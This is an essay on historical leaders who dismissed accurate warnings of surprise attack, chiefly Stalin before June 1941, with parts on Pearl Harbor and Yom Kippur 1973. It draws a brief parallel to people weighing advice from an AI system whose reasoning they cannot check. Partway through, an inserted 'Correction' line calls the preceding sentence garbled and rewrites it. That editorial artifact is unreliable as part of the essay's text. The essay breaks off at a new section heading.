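# Leaders who dismissed accurate warnings of surprise attack, and what this suggests about superhuman AI advice

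## Surprise attacks, warnings and the people who receive them

On 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Israeli commanders were warned that Egypt was about to attack, but kept their tanks back from the forward positions near the Suez Canal. Azar Gat's *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, published by INSS, says they feared Egypt would mistake the movement for the start of an Israeli attack, and that by the time the tanks went forward it was too late.

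Israel suffered a strategic surprise attack that day, meaning an attack that opens a war, or a new phase of one, against a victim whose leaders did not expect it in time to prepare. Scholars emphasize different parts of this definition, and *Strategic Surprise* (Barnea, 2025) collects several versions. For the political scientist Richard Betts, the victim misjudges when, where and how the attack will come. Ariel Levite defines surprise as the sudden discovery that one has been working from a mistaken picture of the threat. Levite's version fits the cases here better, because a government can see the enemy's army clearly and still be wrong about its purpose. The Israeli scholar Zvi Lanir, whose work *Early Warning Revisited* (Shapira, 2025) draws on, called the worst cases "fundamental" surprises, in which the victim learns that it was wrong about its own strength as well as the enemy's plans.

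Surprise gives an attacker a large advantage. According to Barnea, about 200 Israeli aircraft destroyed more than 400 Egyptian ones in the opening strike of the Six-Day War in June 1967. The three main cases here are the German invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941, the Japanese attack on the American naval base at Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and the surprise attack on Israel in 1973. In each case, someone in the victim's government had accurate information about the coming attack.

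### The chain a warning passes through

A warning is a judgment that an attack is likely, passed to someone able to act. *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024), a survey of the field, reports that CIA writers have described the path from having information to being warned as a "fragile chain of warning". The chain has five links: collection, assessment, delivery, belief and response.

Collection means getting the information from a spy, an intercepted message or a photograph. Large armies make this easier because they have to gather tanks, fuel and ammunition near a border before they can cross it. Gat notes that the victims could see these build-ups in almost every case.

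Analysts who see an army on the border still have to assess what it means. The army may be about to invade, but it may also be bluffing to win a concession, guarding against an attack from the other side, or holding an exercise. Israel's military intelligence directorate, AMAN, took the Egyptian build-up of 1973 for an exercise because Egypt had held exercises there for years.

A correct assessment then has to reach someone with authority, and people have reasons to keep it to themselves. The CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), a training guide for American analysts, lists the fear of crying wolf, being wrong, upsetting the group's consensus and annoying superiors. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) points out that superiors may also hold back a warning they dislike. Delivery also takes time. The last messages about a Japanese attack came in on the morning of 7 December 1941,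 when it may already have been too late for the forces at Pearl Harbor to do much with them.

This history is mostly about whether leaders believed the warnings they received. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argued that those in authority "often hear but dismiss correct estimates", and he blamed the major failures of attack warning mainly on the psychology of leaders and less on missed data. Leaders' policies can also keep them from recognising a warning. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* cites research by Douglas Borer, Stephen Twining and Randy Burkett on the Korean War, the 1968 Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. They found that American intelligence had produced unambiguous warning each time, but that presidents and defence officials, busy with policies that had other aims, largely failed to recognise it. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024),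 a study of the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, similarly argues that when leaders' political priorities conflicted with an estimate that war was likely, they followed their priorities.

Even a leader who believes a warning may fail to act on it, or act too late. In *Strategic Warning*, a paper for the CIA's centre for the study of analysis, Davis (2003) examined the public record before the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. He concluded that officials had received and believed a general intelligence warning of a major al-Qaeda attack inside the United States. They did not take protective measures that matched the threat. Davis notes that some observers called this "inconvenient warning", meaning that officials acknowledged the threat in principle but would not accept the political and economic consequences of acting on it. The economist Thomas Schelling had described another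 cause decades earlier, in a passage that appears in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018). He wrote that people cannot respond as a crisis requires until they are sure it has come, and that by then it is usually too late.

A break at any of these links looks the same from outside. The army is unprepared for the attack, and an inquiry later finds papers showing that somebody knew. But each break needs a different repair. More spies would not have helped a ruler who threw away the reports he already had. Making a president more open-minded helps only if someone has written a warning for him to read. Ikani criticizes the habit of calling a whole episode an "intelligence failure" for this reason. If the analysts detected the threat and passed the warning up, and the leaders then ignored it, the label leads people to blame and reform the intelligence services when the fault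 lay with the leaders.

Writers on warning disagree about whether the messenger is responsible for making a leader believe it. According to Proctor, most hold that a warning succeeds only when it persuades. Henry Kissinger, the American national security adviser, also reputedly put the burden on the messenger, saying, "You warned me, but you didn't convince me." A Pentagon handbook on warning counts a warning as successful if it enabled a decision, including a decision to do nothing. Ikani also allows that a leader may weigh a warning on its substance and dismiss it. The handbook's standard seems right for judging leaders, since some warnings deserve dismissal, but it leaves open how an outsider could tell whether a leader seriously considered a warning or only listened politely.

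*Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "The softer view is the more sensible one, since some warnings deserve dismissal, but it leaves open how an outsider could tell a fair hearing from a polite one."*

### Terms for the cases

Writers on intelligence divide warnings into strategic and tactical. A strategic warning is that an enemy is likely to attack, such as "Germany means to invade the Soviet Union this year." A tactical warning gives the place, time and method, such as "German troops will cross the border at dawn on 22 June." Davis compares a government to a homeowner, who cannot know which night a burglar will come but can fit better locks once burglaries in the area are rising. Writers disagree so much about the border between the two kinds that Proctor would drop the terms altogether, but they are still useful in this simple form.

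A signal is information that points to the attack that came, and noise is everything else that competes for attention. In 1973 the Egyptian troops massing at the canal were a signal, and the many earlier exercises that had looked much the same were noise. The terms come from Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor.

Prior probability is how likely the listener thought the attack was before the warning arrived. Gat quotes Eli Zeira, the head of AMAN in 1973, explaining his own prior with two parrots. The listener has to choose between believing a red parrot that predicts war every day and a blue one that never does. The blue parrot has been right for thousands of days.

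Zeira was also a gatekeeper, an official who decides which assessments reach the leader and in what form. Israel's ministers learned of much of the evidence about Egypt through his interpretation of it.

| Case | Who held accurate information | Who did not accept it | Where the chain broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| German invasion of the Soviet Union, June 1941 | Soviet intelligence officers and foreign governments | Stalin himself | Belief |
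| Pearl Harbor, December 1941 | American codebreakers and intelligence staffs, each with some of the pieces | Nobody refused a clear warning, because none named Pearl Harbor | Assessment, then delivery |
| Yom Kippur War, October 1973 | Israel's sources in Egypt, and some officers below the top | Zeira, as gatekeeper | Assessment and delivery |

The last column is simplified, especially for 1973. Ikani attributes part of that failure to the response link, because Israeli leaders received warning but hesitated to mobilise. Calling up the reserves would have hurt the economy and might have pushed Egypt and Syria towards war.

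Pearl Harbor needs a different caution. Wohlstetter wrote that the failure "was not for want of the relevant materials", as quoted in The New York Sun's *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94, Defense Analyst*, yet Barnea summarises the same book as blaming a lack of concrete warnings. Both can be true, because Washington had a great deal of raw information about Japan but nobody turned it into a judgment that Japan was about to strike Hawaii.

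### What hindsight does to the record

Readers of these histories know how they end, and this distorts how they judge the evidence. Suppose twelve informants each name a different month for an invasion, and it comes in June. Readers conclude that the leader should have listened to the June informant and forget the other eleven, although nobody reading the file in January could have known which informant was right.

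So finding a true report in the archives proves less than it seems to. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, draws on Betts's proposition that accurate signals will always be in the intelligence pipeline before a significant failure. If that is right, an inquiry will find one whether the leader was foolish or judged bad evidence carefully. Once events have removed the uncertainty, critics also overrate how well they would have done and underrate the difficulties the analysts faced, according to the CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen*. Analysts, in turn, overrate their own past work. A text from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999) argues that both errors come from how human minds work, not only from self-interest, and that probably no one can fully overcome them.

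The people who lived through the false alarms remembered them, though historians may forget them. According to Betts, who drew on the historian Michael Handel, Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility when a war he had thought likely in May 1973 did not come, and in October he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers.

Warnings that worked are also hard to see in hindsight. If analysts predict an attack and the enemy calls it off because the army went on alert, the prediction turns out false and the analysts look like alarmists. This bears on Gat's INSS article, which lists thirteen attacks, from Japan's on Russia in 1904 to Iraq's on Kuwait in 1990, and concludes that every twentieth-century attempt to open a war by surprise succeeded. Gat considers whether failed attempts may be missing from the list, but argues that historians know the century's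 wars too well for that. He also considers the objection that attackers can wait for a better moment, but still finds an unbroken run of successes astonishing.

The first answer is fair, but the second is weaker, because if an attacker sees that the other side is ready and calls off the attack, there is no war to count. Barnea disputes Gat's view by citing cases where warning helped, such as the Mossad's forecast of the Shah of Iran's fall, which gave Israel a year to stockpile oil. But that forecast was of a revolution, not an attack, so it doesn't change Gat's count.

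We can judge a leader more fairly by considering what other reports they had that day, how reliable each source had been, and what harm a precaution would have done if the warning was false.

### An adviser that cannot act

The same difficulty could arise with artificial intelligence. Superhuman advice here means recommendations from an AI system that judges some matter, such as a foreign army's intentions, better than any human expert, so that people cannot fully check its reasoning. If the system has no power to act, its correct advice, like that of the spy and the analyst, changes nothing until someone with authority believes it. Advice that the listener already agrees with is easy to believe but adds little. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office man who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and boasted that he had been wrong only twice. Correct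 advice in those two years would have been more useful than all his correct denials, but he would have found it the least plausible. Most implausible claims are false, though, so a leader cannot simply resolve to believe them. The question is whether people could recognise the rare true one in time to use it, when they cannot follow the system's reasoning.

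## Stalin and the German invasion of June 1941

Before dawn on 22 June 1941, Germany invaded the Soviet Union on a front from the Baltic to the Black Sea. The two countries had signed a non-aggression pact in August 1939, and the Soviet Union was still shipping grain and oil to Germany in the spring of 1941. In the first battles, German forces broke through the Soviet lines and surrounded hundreds of thousands of soldiers, while German aircraft destroyed Soviet planes on their airfields.

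Joseph Stalin, the Soviet dictator, expected to fight Germany sooner or later. He had added 125 divisions to the army since 1939, according to an account of his last day of peace on the history site Weapons and Warfare, and by June it had 5.37 million men. But he thought he could put the war off until 1942. He accepted the strategic warning that war was coming but refused the tactical warning that the attack was imminent. The historian Kirill Anderson says in the interview *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion* that the Soviet government knew Germany was preparing for war but did not know when it would start.

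### The warnings in order

Hitler signed the plan for the invasion, code-named Barbarossa, on 18 December 1940. Eleven days later the Soviet military attaché in Berlin, Vasily Tupikov, reported that Hitler had ordered preparations for war with the Soviet Union and would declare it in March 1941. According to *Упущенный шанс Сталина* ("Stalin's Lost Chance"), by the Russian historian Meltyukhov, Moscow asked for clarification. The reply from Berlin, on 4 January, said that the information came from a secret order of Hitler's, but that the source had not seen the order himself. The source now spoke of spring instead of March, and added that the Germans hoped to defeat Britain first. The actual plan called for German forces to be ready by 15 May and to crush the Soviet Union even before the war with Britain ended. Tupikov's source was therefore right that Hitler had ordered preparations for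 war, but wrong about the date and about Britain, and Stalin was already inclined to make the same mistake about Britain.

On 20 March 1941 Filipp Golikov, the head of military intelligence, sent the leadership a survey of what his agents had learned. Russia's Presidential Library gives its title as referring to "scenarios of military operations of the German Army against the USSR". Golikov described possible German attacks but concluded that Germany would probably move only after it had beaten Britain or made peace with it. He advised his readers to treat talk of war that spring as disinformation from British, or perhaps German, intelligence. Yet Gorodetsky, in *Stalin und Hitlers Angriff auf die Sowjetunion* (1989), picks out this report and another of 5 May as the ones in which Golikov passed on crucial news about German plans and stressed its importance. The document can be read either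 way because its facts pointed towards an attack despite its conclusion, which is what a reader short of time would have remembered.

More nearly accurate reports followed. The Washington Examiner's *Stalin’s Blindness* quotes a message of 26 March in which the Soviet military mission in Bucharest passed on word from the Romanian general staff that Germany would attack Ukraine and the Baltic states simultaneously in two or three months. On 17 April an intelligence officer in Prague reported that the attack would come in the second half of June. His source was a German officer working undercover as chief engineer at the Škoda works, who had already earned Moscow's trust. According to Gateway to Russia's *Did Stalin know Germany was going to attack the USSR?*, Stalin sent the report back with a note in red pencil: "English provocation. Sort it out!"

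Two days later the British ambassador, Stafford Cripps, delivered a letter from Winston Churchill to Stalin. The Russian military historian Gavrilov quotes its main passage in *Канун войны* ("The Eve of War"). Churchill wrote that after 20 March, when the Germans thought they had secured Yugoslavia, they began to move three of their five tank divisions from Romania to southern Poland, but cancelled the move as soon as they heard of the revolution in Serbia. He left Stalin to work out why Germany would want tanks in Poland. The passage gives no date for an attack, and the letter was sixteen days old by the time Stalin could read it.

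By late April 1941, Moscow was full of rumours of war. On 24 April the German naval attaché there told Berlin that the British ambassador, Stafford Cripps, was predicting war on 22 June, while others said 20 May. He called the rumours "manifestly absurd" in his telegram, which is in ibiblio's *Analytical List of Documents*, a collection of German Foreign Office papers. Hitler did not settle on 22 June until the end of April, so if Cripps did name that day, he was guessing.

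Richard Sorge, a German journalist in Tokyo who spied for Soviet military intelligence, is probably the most famous of the informants whom Stalin ignored. Sorge, who got his information from the German embassy, first predicted an attack at the end of May and then at about 15 June. On 21 June his radio operator sent his report that the German ambassador had called war with the Soviet Union inevitable but had given no date. Meltyukhov finds many inaccurate and contradictory statements in Sorge's published telegrams, and argues that Sorge unwittingly passed on German disinformation because he relied on the embassy.

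The Soviet Union also had two well-placed sources in Berlin, both Germans who opposed the Nazis. Harro Schulze-Boysen, code-named Starshina, worked at the Air Ministry, and Arvid Harnack, code-named Korsikanets ("the Corsican"), worked at the Economics Ministry. On 17 June Vsevolod Merkulov, the head of state security, sent Stalin a report based on their information, warning that Germany had finished its preparations and could attack at any time. According to *Stalin, Trump, and the Politics of Narcissism* (Roberts, 2018), Stalin wrote on the report that the air force source was a disinformer who should go and do something obscene with his own mother.

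Pavel Fitin, who ran foreign intelligence under Merkulov, was in Stalin's office that day. In his memoir, *Soviet Intelligence in World War II*, Fitin recalls that Stalin kept the two men standing and asked what kind of man had reported this. Fitin answered that the source was a German who shared their ideology, worked in the Air Ministry and was very well informed. Stalin replied, "Disinformation! You are free to go." Fitin and Merkulov telegraphed Berlin to check the report. Fitin spent the following days wondering whether his agent had been mistaken, and Germany attacked before they had an answer.

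Fitin wrote this around 1970, and he remembered the Berlin message as naming 22 June. In Anderson's similar account, the agent names 21 or 22 June. But the passage Gavrilov quotes from the 17 June report gives no date. The document is better evidence than the memoir, but it is a weaker warning, because Stalin had been hearing since the spring that Germany might attack at any moment.

In the last days before the invasion, the reports began to agree. A telegram from Sofia on 20 June gave 21 or 22 June as the date of the attack, according to the Presidential Library's *June (before June 22)*. The security police in Leningrad learned that a German firm was calling its specialists home by 22 June, according to another entry at the Presidential Library. The head of the port of Riga reported that all 25 German ships there were preparing to leave on the 21st without finishing their loading. On the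 evening of 21 June, Gerhard Kegel, a Soviet spy in the German embassy in Moscow, slipped out to tell his handler that the staff had orders to move into the building and that everyone expected war that night. German deserters also crossed the border. One, Alfred Liskov, swam the river Bug and told his interrogators that the attack would start at dawn, according to a page of declassified papers at Orlova Center.

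Stalin also had evidence that didn't depend on spies. In April the Soviet government complained to Germany that its planes had crossed the border 80 times between 27 March and 18 April. One of them had landed near Rovno carrying a camera, exposed film and a torn map of Soviet districts. By the evening of 21 June, when the Soviet ambassador in Berlin delivered another protest, there had been 180 more flights. Soviet border troops had orders not to fire at the planes.

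### How many warnings, and how good

The accurate warnings reached Stalin among many that proved wrong. Weapons and Warfare counts at least fourteen specific predicted dates that had passed without an attack by 21 June, including 6 April, 20 April, 18 May, 20 May, 25 May and 15 June. The only predictions still open were "June 21 or 22" and "June 22–25". A listener who has seen that many dates pass has some reason to doubt the next one. Gavrilov adds that the sources kept pushing the date back and hedging it, and he thinks this is why Stalin became so irritable about them.

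Published totals differ because historians count different things. Steury (2006), reviewing *What Stalin Knew* by the former CIA officer David Murphy, mentions a count of 87 separate, credible intelligence warnings to Stalin during 1940 and 1941. The Russian historian Arsen Martirosyan, cited by History News Network, claims that Soviet intelligence gave the exact or almost exact date of the invasion 47 times in the last ten days alone. These totals leave out the reports that pointed the other way. Steury agrees with Murphy's main argument but thinks Murphy accepted too much as warning. German troop movements in July 1940, for example, may have had nothing to do with an attack on the Soviet Union. Meltyukhov similarly complains that editors of published Soviet documents have tended to choose the reports that later events confirmed, so the less reliable ones stay unknown.

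Gavrilov breaks the problem into when, where and with what forces Germany would attack. By the last week before the invasion, Soviet intelligence was roughly right about when but wrong about where. In early June its analysts noted that the build-up in Poland deserved special attention, but other reports of a threat from the south and south-west obscured this. Stalin had told his planners in October 1940 to expect the main blow towards Kiev, because he assumed that Germany would want Ukraine's resources. The main blow came further north, and the Soviet command was not sure of this until five days into the war.

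The estimate of German strength was misleading in a less obvious way. On 1 June Golikov's service counted 120 to 122 German divisions facing the Soviet Union, but it also counted 122 to 126 facing Britain. This even split made Germany look unready to attack the Soviet Union. The actual force in the east was about 200 divisions, 154 of them German, according to Weapons and Warfare. So even if Stalin had believed everything his intelligence service told him, he would still have underestimated the attack and put too much of his army in the south.

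### The beliefs that made the warnings harmless

Stalin had an explanation for each kind of evidence, and most started from something true. He knew Germany had lost the First World War while fighting on two fronts, so he assumed Hitler would finish with Britain before turning east. He also knew Germany was short of raw materials and depended on Soviet deliveries, which an invasion would put at risk.

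Stalin was trying to work out what a sensible German government would do, and senior German diplomats reasoned the same way. On 28 April Ernst von Weizsäcker, the state secretary in the German Foreign Office, wrote that Germany would defeat Russia "only in a military sense" and would lose economically, and that an attack would give Britain new moral strength. The same day, the ambassador to Moscow, Friedrich-Werner von der Schulenburg, told Hitler that Stalin was prepared to make further concessions and could supply up to five million tons of grain the next year.

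Hitler saw attacking the Soviet Union as a way to finish the war against Britain, so Stalin was wrong to assume that Hitler would finish that war first. In a letter to the Italian dictator Benito Mussolini on 21 June, Hitler argued that Britain was fighting on only because it hoped for help from Russia and America. He wrote that Germany could not eliminate America but could eliminate Russia.

Stalin still had to explain why so many German soldiers were on his border. He decided that Hitler meant to demand territory or political concessions in an ultimatum, and had sent the troops to back it up. Stalin had done roughly the same to Finland in 1939. If he was right, he could also expect some notice before an attack. As long as Hitler had demanded nothing, Stalin could believe that the real crisis had not started and that he would be able to negotiate when it did.

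The Germans invented the story of an ultimatum. According to Gavrilov, Hitler's circle never discussed one as a real plan. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, told indiscreet British contacts that he had drawn up the list of demands himself. The staff of the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, spread a rumour that Hitler would ask for a ninety-nine-year lease on Ukraine. The story reached Moscow through a double agent named Berlings. Schulze-Boysen and Harnack, the informants who gave Stalin some of his best warnings, also passed it on, and it gave him his best reason to ignore those warnings.

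Other governments also believed the ultimatum theory, including Britain's, where many officials kept to it even after reading decoded German war orders. According to the papers at ibiblio, the German foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, told the Hungarian prime minister in a strictly confidential message on 15 June that Hitler would probably have to "make certain demands" of the Soviet Union by the beginning of July.

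Stalin tried to get the negotiations started. On 14 June the Soviet news agency TASS published a statement saying that Germany had made no demands and that the rumours of war were a clumsy propaganda manoeuvre. The statement gave Hitler an easy opening to reply, but he said nothing. Goebbels wrote in his diary on 18 June that the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had asked to visit Berlin and that Germany had turned him down.

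Stalin had a further reason to distrust warnings from London, which was that he thought Britain wanted to draw him into the war. Britain did want this, and its diplomacy that spring was likely to confirm his suspicion. On 18 April, the day before he delivered Churchill's letter, Cripps gave the Soviet government a memorandum suggesting that, if the war dragged on, some circles in Britain might be tempted to end it on German terms, which would leave Germany free to expand eastward. Then on 10 May Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy in the Nazi party, flew to Britain to propose peace. Roberts writes that the British kept Hess isolated and spread rumours that he was trying to form an Anglo-German alliance against the Soviet Union. When they later warned Stalin that Germany was about to attack, he did not believe them.

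Finally, Stalin feared that preparing for war could provoke it. He suspected that some German generals wanted a war more than Hitler did and would use any border incident to start one. Two letters supposedly from Hitler to Stalin, which Murphy found in published Russian sources, would have encouraged this suspicion. In them Hitler says he has moved troops east to protect them from British bombing and to hide his preparations for invading Britain, and he promises "on my honor as a head of state" not to attack. He also warns that rogue German units might invade against his wishes, according to Publishers Weekly's *What Stalin Knew* (2005). Steury finds the letters hard to dismiss, though he accepts that some people may question their authenticity. If genuine, they gave Stalin a reason to hold back even after the shooting began.

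The Germans supported the same story in smaller ways. Soldiers dug defensive positions along the border, where Soviet scouts could see them. Berlin told its embassy in Moscow to mention that German troops were travelling from east to west, which was true of eight divisions in the first half of May. When the Soviet ambassador, Vladimir Dekanozov, called on Weizsäcker on 18 June, a map of the Near East was laid out, as if Germany were focused on that region.

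These beliefs let Stalin explain away almost any sign of an attack. He thought the German army was there for blackmail, the spies had fallen for British stories, and the deserters had been sent by generals who wanted a clash. Weapons and Warfare points out that Stalin was right that his files contained disinformation, but he had no idea which parts were false and called whatever he chose not to believe disinformation. Much of what the Germans had planted was reassuring, and he believed it.

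### Fear among the people who reported

The officers who wrote these reports had seen what happened to their predecessors. Fitin recalls that in 1938 and 1939 Moscow called home almost all of its foreign intelligence chiefs, and that many of them fell victim to the purges. He had joined the foreign department in October 1938, after six months of training, and was running it by the following May. Before the meeting on 17 June, he worried that if Stalin disliked something, "any of us could end up in quite an unenviable position". When Stalin remarked that Germany was apparently planning to attack, Fitin and Merkulov said nothing, because the newspapers had printed the TASS denial three days before.

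Ivan Proskurov, Golikov's predecessor as head of military intelligence, insisted on telling Stalin the truth. Stalin dismissed him in July 1940, and a firing squad shot him in October 1941. Golikov suppressed or altered reports that did not fit Stalin's views, and according to Steury he prospered. The Israeli political scientist Bar-Joseph (2018), in *Response to Geoffrey Roberts, Stalin, Trump, and the Politics of Narcissism*, quotes an admission that Golikov reportedly made in 1965: "I distorted intelligence to please Stalin because I feared him." Bar-Joseph takes the quotation from later histories, and by 1965 Golikov may have preferred to admit to fear rather than bad judgement. Still, the admission is consistent with Golikov's report of 20 March, whose conclusion did not match its contents.

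Golikov was a gatekeeper, as Zeira was in Israel in 1973, but Stalin did not depend on him. Meltyukhov counts at least five Soviet bodies that gathered intelligence, including the navy, the foreign ministry and the Comintern, Moscow's organisation of foreign communist parties. Fitin's service sent its most important reports directly to Stalin, so he read and rejected the report of 17 June without Golikov's involvement. Golikov's distortions had more effect on Stalin's overall picture of the intelligence. Meltyukhov thinks the intelligence services had too few capable analysts in Moscow to filter out German disinformation, which left much of the sorting to Stalin.

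The ambassadors were careful too. Ivan Maisky in London had received British information about the German troop concentrations but still wrote on 21 June that he considered an attack unlikely. Dekanozov finally reported from Berlin that an invasion was imminent. Stalin decided that British agents had fed Dekanozov the idea, and remarked that he was "not such a smart fellow" as to see that.

### What Stalin authorised

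Stalin did prepare for war, though mostly for a later one. On 26 April the army began to move forces from Siberia and the Far East towards the western border, but by 22 June only about half of the planned forces, including five divisions, had left. The army also called up reservists, which TASS passed off as routine summer training. Semyon Timoshenko, the defence commissar, and Georgy Zhukov, the chief of the general staff, persuaded Stalin to let them camouflage airfields, tank parks and depots. One of the resolutions on camouflaging aircraft and airfields is dated 20 June.

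Stalin would not let the troops take up firing positions. When units in the Kiev military district moved into the forward zone, Zhukov telegraphed an order to cancel the move, because it could provoke the Germans into an armed clash, and asked who was responsible. This restriction did a lot of damage because the Soviet defence plan assumed there would be time to get ready. The units that had to hold the border were stationed 10 to 50 kilometres behind it and, according to Gavrilov, needed three to nine hours, sometimes more, to reach their positions after an alarm.

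Trade with Germany also continued. On 3 June the Soviet government approved an export of nonferrous metals, according to the Presidential Library. When Stalin heard about the German ships in Riga, he let them go, because Hitler might use their detention as an excuse for war. Meanwhile, more than forty Soviet merchant ships were stuck in German ports.

Stalin began to give way on 21 June. At about 2 p.m. he ordered Moscow's anti-aircraft defences to 75 per cent readiness. A meeting in his office that evening broke up without deciding anything important. Then Zhukov telephoned to say that another German soldier had crossed the border with a warning, and Stalin called him and Timoshenko in. They arrived at 8:50 with a draft directive. Stalin asked whether German generals had sent the deserter to provoke a conflict. Timoshenko answered, "No. We think the defector is telling the truth."

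The directive from this meeting warned that Germany might attack by surprise on 22 or 23 June. It ordered the troops to occupy the border fortifications, disperse the aircraft to field aerodromes and ready the air defences. It reached the army commanders of the Western district between 2:25 and 2:35 a.m. Even the quickest units would have needed until about 5:30 to get into position. The fighting had already started by 5:00, when the duty officer telephoned Fitin.

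### Miscalculation or paranoia?

Roberts and Bar-Joseph debated in 2018 why Stalin misjudged the German threat so badly. Bar-Joseph and the political psychologist Rose McDermott had written a book that attributes the error to his personality. In their view, he was extremely paranoid, identified with Hitler and trusted him, and had a high need for cognitive closure, meaning he wanted firm answers and disliked open questions. Roberts thinks the miscalculation was "perfectly rational, if not excusable", because the reports contradicted each other, Stalin had reasons to think war could be delayed until 1942, and he believed the Red Army would cope if he was wrong.

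Roberts's claim that the reports were contradictory is true of the dates and of Hitler's purpose, but much less true of the build-up itself. Bar-Joseph points out that thousands of signs showed close to four million soldiers deploying along the border, and that no British trick could explain them. This is a good argument against the theory of a British plot, but not against the ultimatum theory, because Germany would also have needed an army to back up an ultimatum. The ultimatum theory became harder to defend in the final days, because Germany was pulling out its ships and specialists and still had not asked for anything.

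Bar-Joseph also asks what type of person could believe that hundreds of previously reliable spies had suddenly become tools of British intelligence. I think the question makes Stalin's position sound stranger than it necessarily was.

To dismiss the warnings, Stalin only had to believe that honest spies were repeating planted stories, and some of them were repeating a planted story about a German ultimatum. But *Just like that* (Fitzpatrick, 2018), a review of Stephen Kotkin's biography of Stalin, describes him as intensely suspicious of almost everyone and not suspicious enough of Hitler. Wishful thinking explains this better than general paranoia does, since a paranoid man should have distrusted the German reassurances at least as much as the British warnings.

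The comparison with the generals is Bar-Joseph's best argument. Zhukov and Timoshenko also wanted to put off war until 1942, but they still judged it highly likely that summer, so the wish for delay cannot by itself explain Stalin's error. The exchange over the deserter supports this. But much of the evidence comes from the generals' own memoirs, and Gorodetsky warns that after Stalin's death the Soviet marshals used their accounts to put all the blame on him. The generals also had a different job from Stalin's. They would be blamed if their troops were not ready, while he had to worry that getting them ready would start a war. That difference alone could lead people with the same evidence and the same aim to disagree.

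The claim that Stalin trusted Hitler is weaker. Bar-Joseph and McDermott quote him calling Hitler a great man after the Nazi purge of 1934. Roberts traces the quotation to Valentin Berezhkov, an official who falsely claimed to have interpreted at a meeting between Stalin and Roosevelt. Anastas Mikoyan, a Soviet minister, recalled a similar remark, but it shows that Stalin admired Hitler's methods, not that he trusted him. Stalin had also massed about 170 divisions in the west. Bar-Joseph does not defend this part of the theory in his reply.

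On cognitive closure, the book argues that Stalin kept the people around him from presenting a different view. Roberts answers that Stalin never stopped the flow of unwelcome intelligence, and the documents support him. Merkulov's service kept sending such reports until the last day, and on the evening of 21 June even Golikov sent Kegel's warning over by courier. But people rarely argued with Stalin. Zhukov recalled that telling him he was mistaken could mean being taken "to have coffee with Beria", the head of the secret police. A ruler can therefore receive every report and still have nobody around him who will tell him what the reports mean when taken together.

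Bar-Joseph's last piece of evidence is the order not to shoot at German reconnaissance planes, which Murphy considered probably Stalin's greatest error. Bar-Joseph is right that fear of British deception cannot explain the order, but other motives can. The Soviet protest of April 1941 shows that the order went back at least to March 1940, when a Soviet attaché told Göring that border troops would not fire as long as the flights were infrequent. Stalin may also have wanted to deter the Germans by letting them see how strong his army was. The order was bad policy, but Stalin need not have been mentally disturbed to give it.

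The two sides also disagree about how much Stalin thought he was risking. Roberts now mainly emphasises overconfidence. On this view, the Soviet command expected to hold the Germans at the frontier and then counter-attack, so a mistake about the date seemed survivable. Weapons and Warfare gives nearly the opposite account, in which the war with Finland had shaken Stalin's faith in the army and he desperately needed the ultimatum to be real. The military plans are better evidence for Roberts's account. In war games in January 1941 the enemy attacked first, but the players started from the Soviet counter-attack and never practised mobilising under fire. Recollections of a frightened Stalin come partly from Nikita Khrushchev, who later led the campaign against Stalin's reputation. Stalin could have been afraid of the war and still have thought that the army would survive its first week.

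The Soviet defector "Viktor Suvorov" made famous a separate theory that Stalin was preparing to attack Germany first, and Meltyukhov supports a different form of it. Most historians reject the theory, and Steury notes that few would call the Red Army of 1941 ready for a grand offensive.

Roberts's account works well for the spring, when the predicted dates kept passing without an attack and invading seemed to be against Germany's interests. It works less well for the last week before the invasion, and Bar-Joseph is right that something more than weak evidence was holding Stalin back by then. It is harder to show that this was a fixed feature of his personality, because both men agree that he learned to use intelligence better that autumn. Stalin could also have taken some of the precautions his generals wanted without being sure of an attack. Gavrilov notes that 40 per cent of the air regiments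 in the western districts shared an airfield with another regiment, so more than 120 planes stood together on each of those airfields. Spreading the planes out on Soviet soil a week before the invasion would have threatened Germany much less than moving troops up to the border, and would have saved some of them if the spies were right.

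## Pearl Harbor and the problem of telling signals from noise

Stalin received reports of who would attack, across which border and, by the end, on which day. American leaders had nothing so specific about Hawaii. In the first week of December 1941, they thought Japan would probably go to war within days and correctly predicted most of the places it would attack, but they did not expect an attack on Pearl Harbor.

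Japan had been at war in China since 1937 and had recently moved troops into French Indochina. The United States, Britain and the Netherlands responded by imposing embargoes and freezing Japanese assets, while Japanese and American diplomats in Washington tried to negotiate a settlement. At about 7:55 a.m. on Sunday, 7 December 1941, planes from Japanese aircraft carriers attacked the American Pacific Fleet at its base on the Hawaiian island of Oahu. The attack killed more than 2,400 Americans, according to the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*.

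### What the codebreakers could read

In 1940 American codebreakers broke Purple, the code Japan's foreign ministry used for its most secret messages. The Americans called the decoded traffic MAGIC, and by late November 1941 it showed that the talks with Japan were close to failure. On 22 November the Japanese foreign minister told the ambassador in Washington to reach a settlement by the 29th, because "after that things are going automatically to happen". On 2 December Tokyo ordered several embassies and consulates to destroy most of their codes. *The Primary Purpose of National Estimating* (Ford, 1991) lists both messages among the things American officers knew before the attack.

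Neither message gave a target. In *Surprise at Pearl Harbor*, a study for the National Park Service, Slackman (1981) found that no Purple message mentioned Pearl Harbor or Hawaii. The navy's chief translator of the messages, Alwin Kramer, thought Japan was about to attack the Kra Isthmus in Southeast Asia. The Japanese army and navy used their own codes, which the Americans could not yet read well enough to follow Japanese military plans.

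Washington protected MAGIC so carefully that few people could use it. A messenger carried each decoded message to a short list of officials, waited while they read it and took it back, so nobody could lay the messages side by side. Lower-level analysts did not know MAGIC existed. General Walter Short, who commanded the army in Hawaii, was not cleared to see it. Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, received no Purple messages from Washington for four months, until late November. Ford adds that the chief of naval operations, Admiral Harold Stark, mistakenly thought Kimmel could decode them himself.

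### A rumour and a study

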